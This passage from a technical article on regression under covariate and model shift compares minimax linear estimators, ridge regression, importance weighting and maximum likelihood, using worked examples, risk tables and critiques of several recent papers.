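Least squares has a risk of $0.01\,(0.1+10)=0.101$. If the target had the same second moments as the source, least squares would have a risk of 0.020 and the minimax estimator 0.018. The shift therefore raises the risk about fivefold, and the best linear estimator lowers the least-squares risk by only a tenth.

The gain is much larger when the source contains less information about the second direction. The table varies $s_2$ and holds everything else fixed.

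| $s_2$ | Least squares | Minimax linear estimator | Share of second coefficient kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.91 | 9% |

In the last two rows, the estimator drops the first direction. Its risk cannot exceed 1, because predicting zero for every input has a worst-case risk of $b^2\max_it_i=1$. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from this fallback rather than from better use of the source.

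That protection depends on the limit $b$. With $b=1$ and $s_2=0.1$, the squared bias is at most 0.009 and the variance is 0.083. If the true coefficient vector had length 2, the squared bias would be four times as large, and the sum of squared bias and variance would be 0.117, which is worse than least squares. The break-even length is about 1.45. Since the developer rarely knows $b$, Lei and colleagues suggest tuning $b$ or $\lambda$, which requires some labelled target data.

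The effect of limiting the length of the coefficient vector also depends on the units of the inputs. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms divides its coefficient by 1,000, so the same limit allows the weight to have a much larger effect on the prediction. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows the coefficients to lie in any given ellipsoid, so each can have its own limit.

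### When the eigenvectors differ

Real source and target matrices seldom have the same eigenvectors. For example, house size and number of rooms may be strongly correlated in one city and only weakly in another. The estimator then has no closed form, but Lei and colleagues show how to compute it as a convex program:

$$\min_{\tau,\,C}\ \Big\{b^2\tau+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_TC\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}C^\top\big)\Big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad(C-I)^\top\Sigma_T(C-I)\preceq\tau I.$$

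The constraint means that the squared bias is at most $\tau$ for every coefficient vector with norm 1. The objective is quadratic in $C$ and linear in $\tau$. If two matrices meet the constraint with $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, their average meets it with the average of $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The program is therefore convex, so every local minimum is global, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time. However, $C$ has $d^2$ entries for $d$ coefficients, so a problem with 1,000 coefficients has a million unknowns in $C$.

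A closed form exists when the target varies in only one direction, so that $\Sigma_T=aa^\top$ for some vector $a$. Only the prediction $a^\top\beta^*$ matters then. If we estimate it by $w^\top\hat\beta_{LS}$, the worst-case risk is

$$b^2\lVert w-a\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}w^\top\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}w.$$

Minimising this over $w$ gives the prediction

$$a^\top(\hat\Sigma_S+\nu I)^{-1}\hat\Sigma_S\,\hat\beta_{LS},\qquad\nu=\frac{\sigma^2}{nb^2}.$$

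This is the prediction of ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\nu\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ to the average squared error that least squares minimizes. Ridge is therefore the minimax linear method for any single target input, with the same penalty for every input. It is not necessarily minimax for a distribution of inputs, because the least favourable coefficients for one input may be harmless for another. Ridge guards against the worst case for each input, even though these cases cannot all occur together.

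### How much a nonlinear estimator could gain

Lei and colleagues show that nonlinear estimators cannot do much better than linear ones when the two matrices share eigenvectors or the target has only one direction. In both cases, the minimax linear risk is at most 1.25 times the smallest worst-case risk of any estimator. In the two-direction example, no method can therefore guarantee a risk below $0.091/1.25=0.073$ from the same labels.

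The factor comes from the problem of estimating a number between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ from a single observation with Gaussian noise. A linear rule multiplies the observation by a constant, so it sometimes gives an answer outside the interval, which a nonlinear rule can avoid. Earlier work in statistics showed that the best linear rule still has at most 1.25 times the risk of the best rule of any kind.

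The factor of 1.25 also holds for many coefficients, which can be shown using boxes inside the ball of permitted coefficient vectors. A box limits each coefficient separately, so the problem splits into one-dimensional problems, and the factor applies to each. The linear minimax risk over the ball equals the linear minimax risk over its hardest box. Because the ball contains that box, a nonlinear estimator's worst-case risk over the ball is at least its worst-case risk over the box. The argument requires shared eigenvectors, because otherwise the coordinates do not separate.

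Liu and colleagues cover the general case, with a larger constant. They prove that every estimator has a worst-case risk of at least

$$\min_C\ \Big\{\frac{b^2}{\pi^2}\big\lVert(C-I)^\top\Sigma_T(C-I)\big\rVert+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_TC\Sigma_S^{-1}C^\top\big)\Big\},$$

where $\Sigma_S$ is the second-moment matrix of the source distribution and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue. The convex program above minimises the same expression without the $\pi^2$, and with the source sample in place of the distribution. When the sample is large enough for the two to agree, the linear estimator is therefore within a factor of $\pi^2\approx10$ of the best possible, whatever the eigenvectors. The true gap can be much smaller. In the two-direction example, the lower bound is 0.050, compared with a linear risk of 0.091.

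Liu and colleagues describe the earlier guarantee as limited to linear estimators, overlooking the 1.25 result. They also use a slightly different estimator, with the exact matrix $\Sigma_S$ in place of the sample version used in least squares. This adds an error that remains even when the labels have no noise, a case in which least squares recovers the coefficients exactly. For Gaussian inputs, their upper bound replaces $\sigma^2$ in the variance with $2\sigma^2+6b^2\lVert\Sigma_S\rVert$. If $\sigma^2=1$, $b=1$ and the largest source eigenvalue is 1, this term is 8 instead of 1. For someone who has the source inputs, their lower bound is more useful than their upper bound.

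Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, had already proved a lower bound for any pair of matrices. With one label per input, no labelled target data and the same coefficients in both domains, it is

$$0.006\,(d-1)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\min_i\frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

for at least 21 coefficients, written here for shared eigenvectors. Their proof picks many coefficient vectors whose predictions differ clearly on the target, then shows that the source labels are too noisy to tell which vector is the true one. To limit how well the source can distinguish them, it treats every direction as if it were the one where the source is most informative relative to its importance on the target. This is why only the smallest ratio $t_i/s_i$ appears.

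Lei and colleagues replace the smallest ratio with the sum of all the ratios. Suppose there are 22 coefficients, from eleven copies of the two-direction example with ratios 0.1 and 10, and no effective limit on the coefficients' size. The older bound is then $0.013\,\sigma^2/n$, and the newer one is $111\,(\sigma^2/n)/1.25\approx89\,\sigma^2/n$, about 7,000 times as high. However, the older bound covers cases that the newer one does not, such as unequal eigenvectors and small neural networks.

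### What the learner needs from the target

The calculations so far assume that the learner knows $\Sigma_T$. In practice, the learner estimates it from $n_U$ unlabelled target inputs and solves the same convex program with the estimate. For Gaussian target inputs, Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting worst-case risk is, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, at most

$$\left(1+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{n_U}}\right)\right)R_L,$$

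as long as $n_U$ is much larger than $d+\log(1/\alpha)$. Other distributions with light tails add a constant.

With enough inputs, the estimated matrix is within a small percentage of $\Sigma_T$ in every direction at once. The estimated risk of every candidate is then off by at most that percentage, so the candidate with the lowest estimated risk has nearly the lowest true risk. With 50 coefficients, 2,000 unlabelled inputs and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.16, ignoring the hidden constant. Four times as many inputs would halve it. The number of inputs required depends on the number of coefficients but not on how far the target is from the source, unlike the sample size importance weighting needs. However, a distant target can still make $R_L$ large.

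Some methods do well without any knowledge of the target. Liu and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each source example. It fits the directions with large source eigenvalues and leaves the coefficients in the other directions close to zero. Suppose the source eigenvalues fall as $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, and both the length of the coefficient vector and the density ratio are bounded. Then the method's worst-case risk over all such targets falls as fast as possible as $n$ grows, apart from logarithmic factors. This result concerns only the worst target and ignores constants, so knowing $\Sigma_T$ may still help considerably with a particular target.

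Labelled target examples are worth more than unlabelled ones, as long as the coefficients are the same. Lei and colleagues combine the two labelled samples in one least-squares estimate, whose variance is $\sigma^2(n\hat\Sigma_S+n_T\hat\Sigma_T)^{-1}$, where $n_T$ and $\hat\Sigma_T$ describe the labelled target sample. They then shrink it as before. In the two-direction example, let $\sigma^2=1$ and $n=100$, and add ten labelled target examples with typical inputs. The least-squares risk falls from 0.101 to

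$$\frac{0.1}{100+1}+\frac{1}{10+10}\approx0.051,$$

and the minimax risk falls from 0.091 to 0.048. Reaching 0.051 by least squares without target labels would take about 98 more source examples. Ten labels from the right place therefore do more than the best choice of $C$, which reduces the risk by only 0.010.

### Ridge regression in the worst case

In coordinates where the matrices are diagonal, ridge keeps a share $s_i/(s_i+\nu)$ of each least-squares coefficient. It shrinks coefficients most in the directions that vary least in the source, whether or not those directions matter on the target. In the two-direction example, ridge shrinks the second coefficient more than the first, while the minimax estimator shrinks the first more.

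This makes almost no difference there. With the best penalty, ridge's worst-case risk is within 1% of the minimax linear risk in every row of the table, because a single direction accounts for nearly all of the risk and ridge is exactly minimax for a single direction.

Lei and colleagues construct a case in which ridge does much worse than the minimax linear estimator. All source eigenvalues are 1, so ridge shrinks every direction by the same share. The target has a few important directions and many unimportant ones. Even with the best penalty, ridge has a worst-case risk at least $d^{1/4}/2$ times the minimax linear risk, which is a factor of 5 for $d=10{,}000$.

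At this size, about 11 directions have $t_i=1$ and the other 9,989 have $t_i=0.01$, with $b^2=100\,\sigma^2/n$. The minimax estimator uses $\lambda\approx0.1$, so it multiplies each coefficient with $t_i=1$ by about 0.9 and sets the rest to zero. The table gives the worst-case risks in units of $\sigma^2/n$.

| Estimator | Important coefficients kept | Other coefficients kept | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
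| Least squares | 100% | 100% | 111 |
| Always predict zero | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Ridge, best penalty | 47% | 47% | 53 |
| Minimax linear | 90% | 0% | 10 |

Each unimportant direction contributes little variance, but together they contribute about 100 units to the risk of least squares. Ridge can reduce that variance only by also shrinking the 11 coefficients that matter. (The paper's appendix prints $\mu=1$ for $1/\lambda$ in this example, which would make the minimax risk zero. Its own condition gives $\mu=d^{1/4}$, and the separation then follows as stated.)

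A small change to ridge removes most of the gap. Lei and colleagues also consider a version that multiplies each coefficient by $t_i/(t_i+\nu)$, so the amount of shrinkage depends on the target. With the best penalty, its worst-case risk in this example is about 10.4, against 9.9 for the minimax estimator. Nearly all of the minimax estimator's advantage over ordinary ridge therefore comes from using the target's second moments rather than from the exact minimax formula.

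### Ridge regression on average

The ranking changes if we average over possible coefficients instead of guarding against the worst. Suppose the coefficients are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance $v$. Ridge with a penalty of $\sigma^2/(nv)$ has the lowest average risk on every target because it equals the posterior mean, the average of $\beta^*$ given the labels. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in every direction at once, so it remains optimal however the target weights the directions. Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), in *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, reach a related conclusion for data that come in clusters with different inputs. When the coefficients are random, one well-tuned ridge predictor fitted to all the data always beats a combination of predictors tuned on each cluster.

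The example that separates the two methods also shows how much the criterion matters. If the coefficient vector has length $b$ but a random direction, the minimax estimator has an average risk of 9.9 in the same units. Ridge with a penalty of 100, the best for this purpose, has an average risk of 1.1. It keeps only 1% of each coefficient, and always predicting zero does about as well, because the signal in a typical direction is too weak to be worth estimating. The minimax estimator is noisier because it must also work when the whole signal lies in the 11 important directions. With a larger $\lambda$, it would also predict nearly zero and have a similar average risk.

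These facts make one of the paper's simulations hard to interpret. Lei and colleagues drew 50 coefficients from a standard normal distribution and rescaled them to length $\sqrt{50}$, so every direction was equally likely. They used 2,000 labelled source examples, noise of variance 1 and 2,000 unlabelled target inputs. The target eigenvalues were proportional to $1/i$ and the source eigenvalues to $1/i^\alpha$, for various values of $\alpha$. Over 40 runs, their estimator had a lower average risk than both versions of ridge, and the gap tended to widen as the source and target differed more.

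That cannot happen on average with fixed penalties. The average risk of a linear estimator depends on the coefficients only through their variances and correlations. Rescaling the coefficient vector to a fixed length leaves these the same as for independent coefficients with variance 1. Ridge with a penalty of $1/2{,}000$ is therefore the best linear estimator on average, and the minimax estimator is also linear. For example, let $t_i=1/i$ and $s_i=1/i^2$.

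| Estimator, each with its best penalty | Average risk | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ridge | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Minimax linear | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The ridge penalty that minimizes average risk is about 2.6 times the one that minimizes worst-case risk, so no single penalty achieves both of the ridge figures. The minimax estimator's two figures agree because it has the same risk for every coefficient vector of length $\sqrt{50}$. Its risk is lower than ridge's in the worst case but higher on average.

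The minimax estimator's reported lead over ridge is most likely due to tuning. Both methods' penalties were chosen using 200 labelled target examples. If two candidates' predictions typically differ by 0.3, the difference between their validation errors has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as the average gap between the two methods in the table. Noise of that size can lead to a poor choice of penalty. This may have hurt ridge more, or ridge's list of candidate penalties may have been too coarse. A small real advantage remains possible, because choosing the penalty from labels means that neither method is strictly linear.

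In other simulations, Lei and colleagues varied how strongly the coefficients pointed in directions that matter on the target. Their estimator's lead grew as this alignment got stronger. The argument for ridge does not apply in these simulations, because the directions were no longer equally likely. Rotating the eigenvectors while keeping the eigenvalues fixed made little difference.

The 200 labelled target examples used to set the penalty would have been far more useful as training data. With the eigenvalues in the last table, adding them to the training set would reduce the risk of ordinary least squares from 0.64 to about 0.16, well below the risk of any method in the table. This requires neither a penalty nor an estimate of $\Sigma_T$.

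## What if the true relationship is not linear, or changes as well?

The minimax estimator assumes that the expected label is a linear function of the input, with the same coefficients in source and target. Real relationships are often curved. Even if the curve stays the same, the best-fitting line can change when the input distribution changes, so least squares on source data can give the wrong line for the target, no matter how much source data there is.

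### One curve, several best lines

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example where the labels equal $x^2$ plus noise, so the best-fitting line depends on where the inputs lie.

| Inputs spread evenly between | Best line |
|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | $1/3$ (flat) |
| 0 and 1 | $x-1/6$ |
| −1 and 0 | $-x-1/6$ |

The curve is the same in every row, so moving from one row to another is covariate shift. The linear model is misspecified, which means no line matches the true relationship. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves that the best linear coefficients are the same for every input distribution if and only if the true relationship is linear.

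Suppose the source inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the target inputs between 0 and 1. Least squares on the source predicts 1/3 for every input, which gives an excess risk of 0.083 on the target. The best line for the target misses the curve by a mean squared error of only 0.006. Most of the error in predicting the curve therefore comes from fitting the line to the source instead of the target.

### Weighting the squared errors

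Weighted least squares multiplies each squared error by the density ratio $w_i=w(x_i)$:

$$\hat\beta_W=\arg\min_\beta\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2.$$

Let $\beta_T^*$ be the best linear coefficients on the target, and let $a_T(x)$ be the gap between the true expected label and $x^\top\beta_T^*$. With noise $z_i$, each label is $x_i^\top\beta_T^*+a_T(x_i)+z_i$, so

$$\hat\beta_W-\beta_T^*=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i w_ix_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\frac1n\sum_i w_ix_i\big(a_T(x_i)+z_i\big).$$

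The matrix in brackets converges to $\Sigma_T$, because weighting turns source averages into target averages. The other average converges to $\mathbb E_T[x\,a_T(x)]$, which is zero because $\beta_T^*$ minimises the target error. The weighted estimate therefore converges to the right line. Lei and colleagues show that for large $n$ its errors are approximately Gaussian with covariance $M/n$, where

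$$M=\Sigma_T^{-1}\,\mathbb E_T\big[w(x)\,(a_T(x)^2+\sigma^2)\,xx^\top\big]\,\Sigma_T^{-1}.$$

The excess risk is then about $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_TM)/n$. Large weights raise it directly, and so does curvature, which acts as extra noise.

In the example, the weight is 2 for inputs above 0 and 0 for the rest, so weighting discards half the data. With noise of variance 1, the excess risk is about $4.03/n$ with weights and $0.083+2.23/n$ without them, so weighting has the lower risk once $n$ exceeds about 22. With noise of variance 10, $n$ must exceed about 240.

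Weighting can increase the excess risk by far more. In the earlier Gaussian example with 40 coordinates, unweighted least squares had an excess risk of $50\sigma^2/n$. If the true relationship is linear, the same calculation gives about $941{,}000\,\sigma^2/n$ for weighted least squares.

These figures assume that the developer knows the weights. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) shows that, for a related estimator, estimating the weights adds terms to the variance from both the source and target samples.

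### Shrinking the weighted estimate

Lei and colleagues reduce this variance by multiplying $\hat\beta_W$ by a matrix $C$. They choose $C$ with the convex program from the last section, but replace $\sigma^2\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}$ with an estimate $\hat M$ of $M$. They compute $\hat M$ using the squared residuals of the weighted fit in place of $a_T(x)^2+\sigma^2$.

They claim that, for large samples, this estimator matches the minimax linear risk whenever the possible true functions form a compact class that contains the negative of each member. This doesn't hold for every such class. One counterexample is the class of linear functions with coefficients of length at most $b$, for which shrinking the unweighted estimate gives a lower risk. The proof drops a term that is zero when all weights are equal but generally nonzero otherwise. The estimator is still a sensible way to limit variance, though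 it isn't always the best linear estimator.

### Two experiments with nonlinear data

In a simulation, Lei and colleagues generated labels from a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. They used 2,000 source examples with 50 features. The $i$-th source eigenvalue was proportional to $i$, the $i$-th target eigenvalue was proportional to $1/i$, and each matrix had its own random eigenvectors. They used another 500 labelled target examples to tune the methods.

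Exact density ratios would have been unusable. With the paper's scaling of the matrices, the target variance in one direction is about 5.5, while the source variance is at most 1.7 in any direction. By the earlier formula for Gaussians, $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$ is then infinite, and so is $M$. Lei and colleagues instead sorted the examples into ten levels by estimated ratio, gave them weights from 1 to 10, and raised these to a power between 0 and 1 that they chose by validation. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), a power near 0 gives the stable unweighted fit, while a power near 1 corrects more of the shift but lets a few examples dominate the fit.

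Over 40 runs, reweighting had a lower excess risk than ordinary least squares but a higher one than ridge regression, and the shrunken weighted estimator did best. However, the simulation does not test whether weighting can correct for a change in the best linear coefficients between source and target. A ReLU unit computes $\max(u,0)=u/2+|u|/2$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero in both domains, so $|u|$ is uncorrelated with every input. The best linear coefficients therefore come entirely from the $u/2$ terms and are the same in both domains. The $|u|/2$ terms add noise and can change only the intercept, if the model has one, so the gains must come from lower variance or from tuning.

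The other experiment used real portraits from American high school yearbooks, with the year of the photograph (1905 to 2013) as the label. Lei and colleagues split the portraits so that 63.2% of the source and 43.4% of the target showed men, and they report an improvement over the baselines across different reweighting strengths. This shift is mild. If only the share of men changed, the weights would be 0.69 for men and 1.54 for women, and reweighting would cut the effective sample size by only about 14%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about large weights, which are the main difficulty in the theory.

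### When source data alone are enough

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict both weighting and target-dependent shrinkage. It studies models with a fixed number of parameters in which some parameter value describes the labels exactly. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed source labels most probable, which is ordinary least squares when the noise is Gaussian.

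Let $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ be the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an average source or target example reveals about the parameters. With probability at least $1-2\alpha$, the excess risk of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{n}\,\log\frac d\alpha,$$

once $n$ is large enough. For linear regression with noise of variance 1, the trace is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{-1})$, the same quantity as in the least-squares risk. Ge and colleagues also prove that no estimator can guarantee an average excess risk below $\frac1{50n}$ times the trace for all parameters in a given ball. Neither result limits the density ratio. Maximum likelihood is therefore optimal up to a constant and a logarithm, even though it ignores the target.

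The two papers agree once we take the sample size into account. For a fixed norm bound $b$, the minimax estimator shrinks less as the source sample grows and approaches least squares. In the two-direction example from the last section, shrinkage reduced the risk by a tenth, but with ten times as many examples it would reduce the risk by only 1%. In the example with 10,000 coefficients, least squares had 11 times the minimax risk, but with a thousand times as many source examples its risk would be only 9% higher. The lower bound of Ge and colleagues applies only above a sample size that grows as the ball of permitted parameters shrinks, so it does not cover cases where a tight norm bound makes shrinkage useful.

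The number of examples required can be large. For the Gaussian shift in 40 coordinates, the threshold for linear regression is about 3,800 examples, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, Ge and colleagues give a threshold of $d^4$ examples for $d$ features even without a shift, or about 2.6 million for 40 features, though they say fewer may be enough. They also argue that large modern models are approximately well specified, but a large $d$ makes these thresholds harder to meet.

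Maximum likelihood can fail when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues again use $y=x^2$ plus noise, and fit a line through the origin. The inputs have variance 1 and are centred at −10 in the source and 10 in the target. The best slope on the target is 10.2, but least squares on the source converges to −10.2. Weighted least squares converges to 10.2.

That convergence has no practical value here. The density ratio is $\exp(20x)$, so $\mathbb E_S[w^2]=\exp(400)$. In a million source examples, the largest input is typically about −5.2, and it outweighs all the others. A line through the origin fitted to this one example has a slope of about −5, which still has the wrong sign.

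The finite-sample guarantee for weighting requires the density ratio to stay below a limit $W$, which rules out such cases. Ge and colleagues show that weighting can be optimal up to a constant. In their construction, the target inputs fill a ball and the source inputs fill a larger ball with $W$ times the volume. The labels follow one linear rule inside the small ball and an unrelated rule outside it. Source examples outside the small ball give no information about the target, so weighting loses nothing by discarding them. This is a single extreme case, and the paper gives no general lower bound for misspecified models.

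The choice between weighted and unweighted regression depends on how curved the true relationship is and how much data there is. A developer can compare the two fits. If the true relationship is linear, both estimate the same coefficients under covariate shift, so a difference well beyond the noise is evidence that the linear model is misspecified. Agreement within the noise is weak evidence of linearity if the effective sample size is small.

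### When the coefficients change

Under model shift, the true coefficients are $\beta_T^*$ on the target and $\beta_T^*+\delta$ on the source. Lei and colleagues assume that $\delta$ has length at most $\eta$, and that $\beta_T^*$ has length at most $b$ as before. The learner cannot separate $\beta_T^*$ from $\delta$ using source data alone, so it also needs labelled target examples.

Let $\bar\beta_S$ and $\bar\beta_T$ be the least-squares estimates from the two labelled samples, of sizes $n_S$ and $n_T$. The combined estimator is $A_1\bar\beta_S+A_2\bar\beta_T$ for some matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. Its bias is $(A_1+A_2-I)\beta_T^*+A_1\delta$, and its variance adds

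$$V=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_S}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_TA_1\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}A_1^\top\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_T}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_TA_2\hat\Sigma_T^{-1}A_2^\top\big)$$

to the excess risk. (The paper's printed program omits $\Sigma_T$ from $V$, although its appendix includes the factor in the same calculation without model shift.)

The worst case over $\beta_T^*$ and $\delta$ together is hard to compute. The inequality $\lVert u+v\rVert^2\le2\lVert u\rVert^2+2\lVert v\rVert^2$ separates the two parts of the bias and gives a convex program:

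$$\begin{aligned}\min_{A_1,A_2,\tau_1,\tau_2}\ &2b^2\tau_1+2\eta^2\tau_2+V\\\text{subject to}\ &(A_1+A_2-I)^\top\Sigma_T(A_1+A_2-I)\preceq\tau_1I,\\&A_1^\top\Sigma_TA_1\preceq\tau_2I.\end{aligned}$$

The resulting estimator has at most twice the minimax linear risk. To see why, let $u$ and $v$ be the two parts of the worst-case bias, measured on the target. They cannot point in opposing directions, since flipping the sign of $\beta_T^*$ would then make the total bias larger. Therefore $\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2\le\lVert u+v\rVert^2$, and the program's objective is at most twice the true worst-case risk of any candidate. The objective is also never below that risk, so minimising it loses at most a factor of 2.

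If the source and target matrices share eigenvectors, Lei and colleagues also show that the estimator's worst-case risk is at most 27 times the smallest that any estimator can achieve, including nonlinear ones. As in the last section, they split the problem into boxes and then into single coordinates. In each coordinate, they choose two possible values of the target coefficient and use the model shift to cancel as much of the difference between them as possible. No method can reliably tell these values apart, so the best linear risk is within a factor of 13.5 of the best possible, and multiplying by 2 gives the factor of 27.

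The proof includes the factor of 2 twice. The calculation for one coordinate already uses the relaxed objective, and the same argument over boxes applies directly to that objective. This gives 13.5 for the whole estimator. Both figures are upper bounds, and the real gap may be much smaller.

### When source data stop helping

A single coefficient shows how quickly the source loses its value. Suppose there is no limit $b$, and let $v_S$ and $v_T$ be the variances of the source and target estimates. If the source estimate gets weight $a$ and the target estimate $1-a$, the worst-case risk is $a^2(v_S+\eta^2)+(1-a)^2v_T$ for inputs with mean square 1. The best weight and the resulting risk are

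$$a=\frac{v_T}{v_T+v_S+\eta^2},\qquad R=\Big(\frac1{v_T}+\frac1{v_S+\eta^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Model shift acts like extra variance in the source estimate, and no amount of source data removes it. The table shows worst-case risks, in thousandths, for 2,000 source labels, 500 target labels and a noise variance of 1.

| $\eta$ | Source only | Target only | All examples pooled | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
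| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 2.0 | 26 | 1.9 |

Pooling weights every example equally and hurts once $\eta$ exceeds 0.05. The best combination never does worse than the target alone, but at $\eta=0.2$ it gives the source a weight of only 5% and gains almost nothing. Its advantage over using only the better of the two datasets is largest at $\eta\approx0.04$, where source and target are equally good, because averaging them halves the risk.

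Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with 50 coefficients and the same sample sizes. They drew $\delta$ in a random direction and raised its length from 0 to $b$. Ridge regression on the source got steadily worse, and eventually did worse than ridge regression on the target. Their estimator got slightly worse but still did better than both, with its largest percentage gain near $\eta/b=0.2$. They compared it only with methods that use one of the two samples, so the result does not show that it beats simpler ways of combining them.

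The calculation also needs a value for $\eta$. In the one-coefficient example, the difference between the source and target estimates has a standard error of 0.05, the same size as the shift at which pooling starts to hurt, so a harmful shift of that size is hard to detect from the data. It is safer to overestimate $\eta$ than to underestimate it. Assuming a shift of 0.02 when the true shift is 0.1 gives a risk of 5.2 thousandths, far worse than using the target alone, while assuming 0.1 when the true shift is 0.02 gives a risk of 1.4 thousandths, which is still better than using the target alone.

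### Detecting harmful source data

Negative transfer occurs when source data make predictions on the target worse. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, try to prevent it by deciding how many source examples to add. They fit ridge regression to the target data plus $n$ source examples and define the transfer gain as the resulting drop in target error. The gain depends on the unknown coefficients, so they estimate these and correct for the noise in the estimates, which would otherwise make source and target look further apart than they are. They add source examples in chunks and accept a chunk only if a statistical test supports a gain. They prove that this method avoids negative transfer with high probability, and report that it consistently outperforms other methods on synthetic and real data.

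In the one-coefficient example with a shift of 0.1, the target error without a ridge penalty is

$$0.01\Big(\frac n{n+500}\Big)^2+\frac1{n+500}.$$

The first few source examples help because they reduce the variance immediately, while the bias grows with the square of their share. The best number is about 56, which lowers the risk from 2.0 to 1.9 thousandths. With more than 125, the risk is higher than with no source examples. Using all 2,000 with a low weight lowers the risk to 1.7 thousandths, because it averages out more of the source noise for the same bias. A rule that only accepts or rejects examples lacks this advantage, but it can be used without knowing $\eta$ in advance.

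A developer with several source datasets can also test how each one affects prediction error on the target. *Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model* (2025) splits the labelled target data into three parts. For each source, it fits a model to that source and two of the parts, then measures the error on the third. It keeps the source only if the average error exceeds that of a model fitted to target data alone by no more than a set threshold. This check doesn't require estimating the distance between the source and target coefficients, but it uses the same scarce target labels, and a small validation set can fail to reveal a modest increase in error.

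Whether transfer counts as harmful also depends on the baseline. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) calls transfer harmful if it does worse than well-tuned ridge regression on the target, which is a stricter test than comparing it with least squares. The learner in this paper receives fitted source models instead of source data. When those models have more parameters than training examples, the learner may need to combine several of them to beat ridge regression.

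*Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) considers linear models when source data are also scarce. It calls preventing negative transfer a major open problem, along with giving reliable probabilities for predictions that use source data.

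## What happens with flexible models and more parameters than examples?

Flexible models can fit a curve that no line fits, so they avoid the misspecification that makes importance weights useful in linear regression. However, their predictions in each region of the input space depend mostly on training examples in or near that region, so they usually predict badly in parts of the target distribution with few such examples. In linear regression, a large density ratio may do no harm because every example helps estimate the same coefficients.

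### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, which amounts to linear regression on an unlimited number of features $\phi_j(x)$. Write the fitted function as $f=\sum_j\theta_j\phi_j$, with features that are uncorrelated on the target and have mean square 1 there. Its size is $\lVert f\rVert^2=\sum_j\theta_j^2/m_j$, where the numbers $m_j$ fall towards zero, so a function needs a large norm to make much use of the later features. Kernel ridge regression minimises

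$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\nu\lVert f\rVert^2.$$

Nothing in this formula refers to the target. Even so, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, prove that it is nearly optimal under covariate shift if the density ratio never exceeds a limit $B$. In that case the mean square of any function on the target is at most $B$ times its mean square on the source, so an error that is small on the source cannot be huge on the target. For a true function $f^*$, a penalty that is not too small and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the excess risk is with high probability at most

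$$4\nu B\lVert f^*\rVert^2+80\,\sigma^2B\,\frac{\log n}n\sum_j\frac{m_j}{m_j+\nu B}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The sum is roughly the number of features with $m_j$ above $\nu B$, which are the ones the penalty leaves mostly intact. If $m_j$ falls as $j^{-a}$ with $a>1$, the best penalty gives an excess risk of order

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2B\log n}n\Big)^{a/(a+1)}.$$

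For every $B$, there are source and target distributions for which no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor and the logarithm. In the worst case, $n$ source examples are about as useful as $n/B$ target examples. With $a=2$ and $B=8$, the excess risk is four times as high as without a shift.

The developer needs $B$ only to choose the penalty $\nu$, which should be proportional to $B^{-1/(a+1)}$. For $a=2$ and $B=8$, that means half the usual penalty. Shrinkage on the target still increases, because it is determined by $\nu B$, which rises fourfold in this example. A region with few source examples contributes little to the average squared error, so even a mild penalty flattens the function there. This is consistent with the minimax linear estimator, which also shrinks more when the source is less informative.

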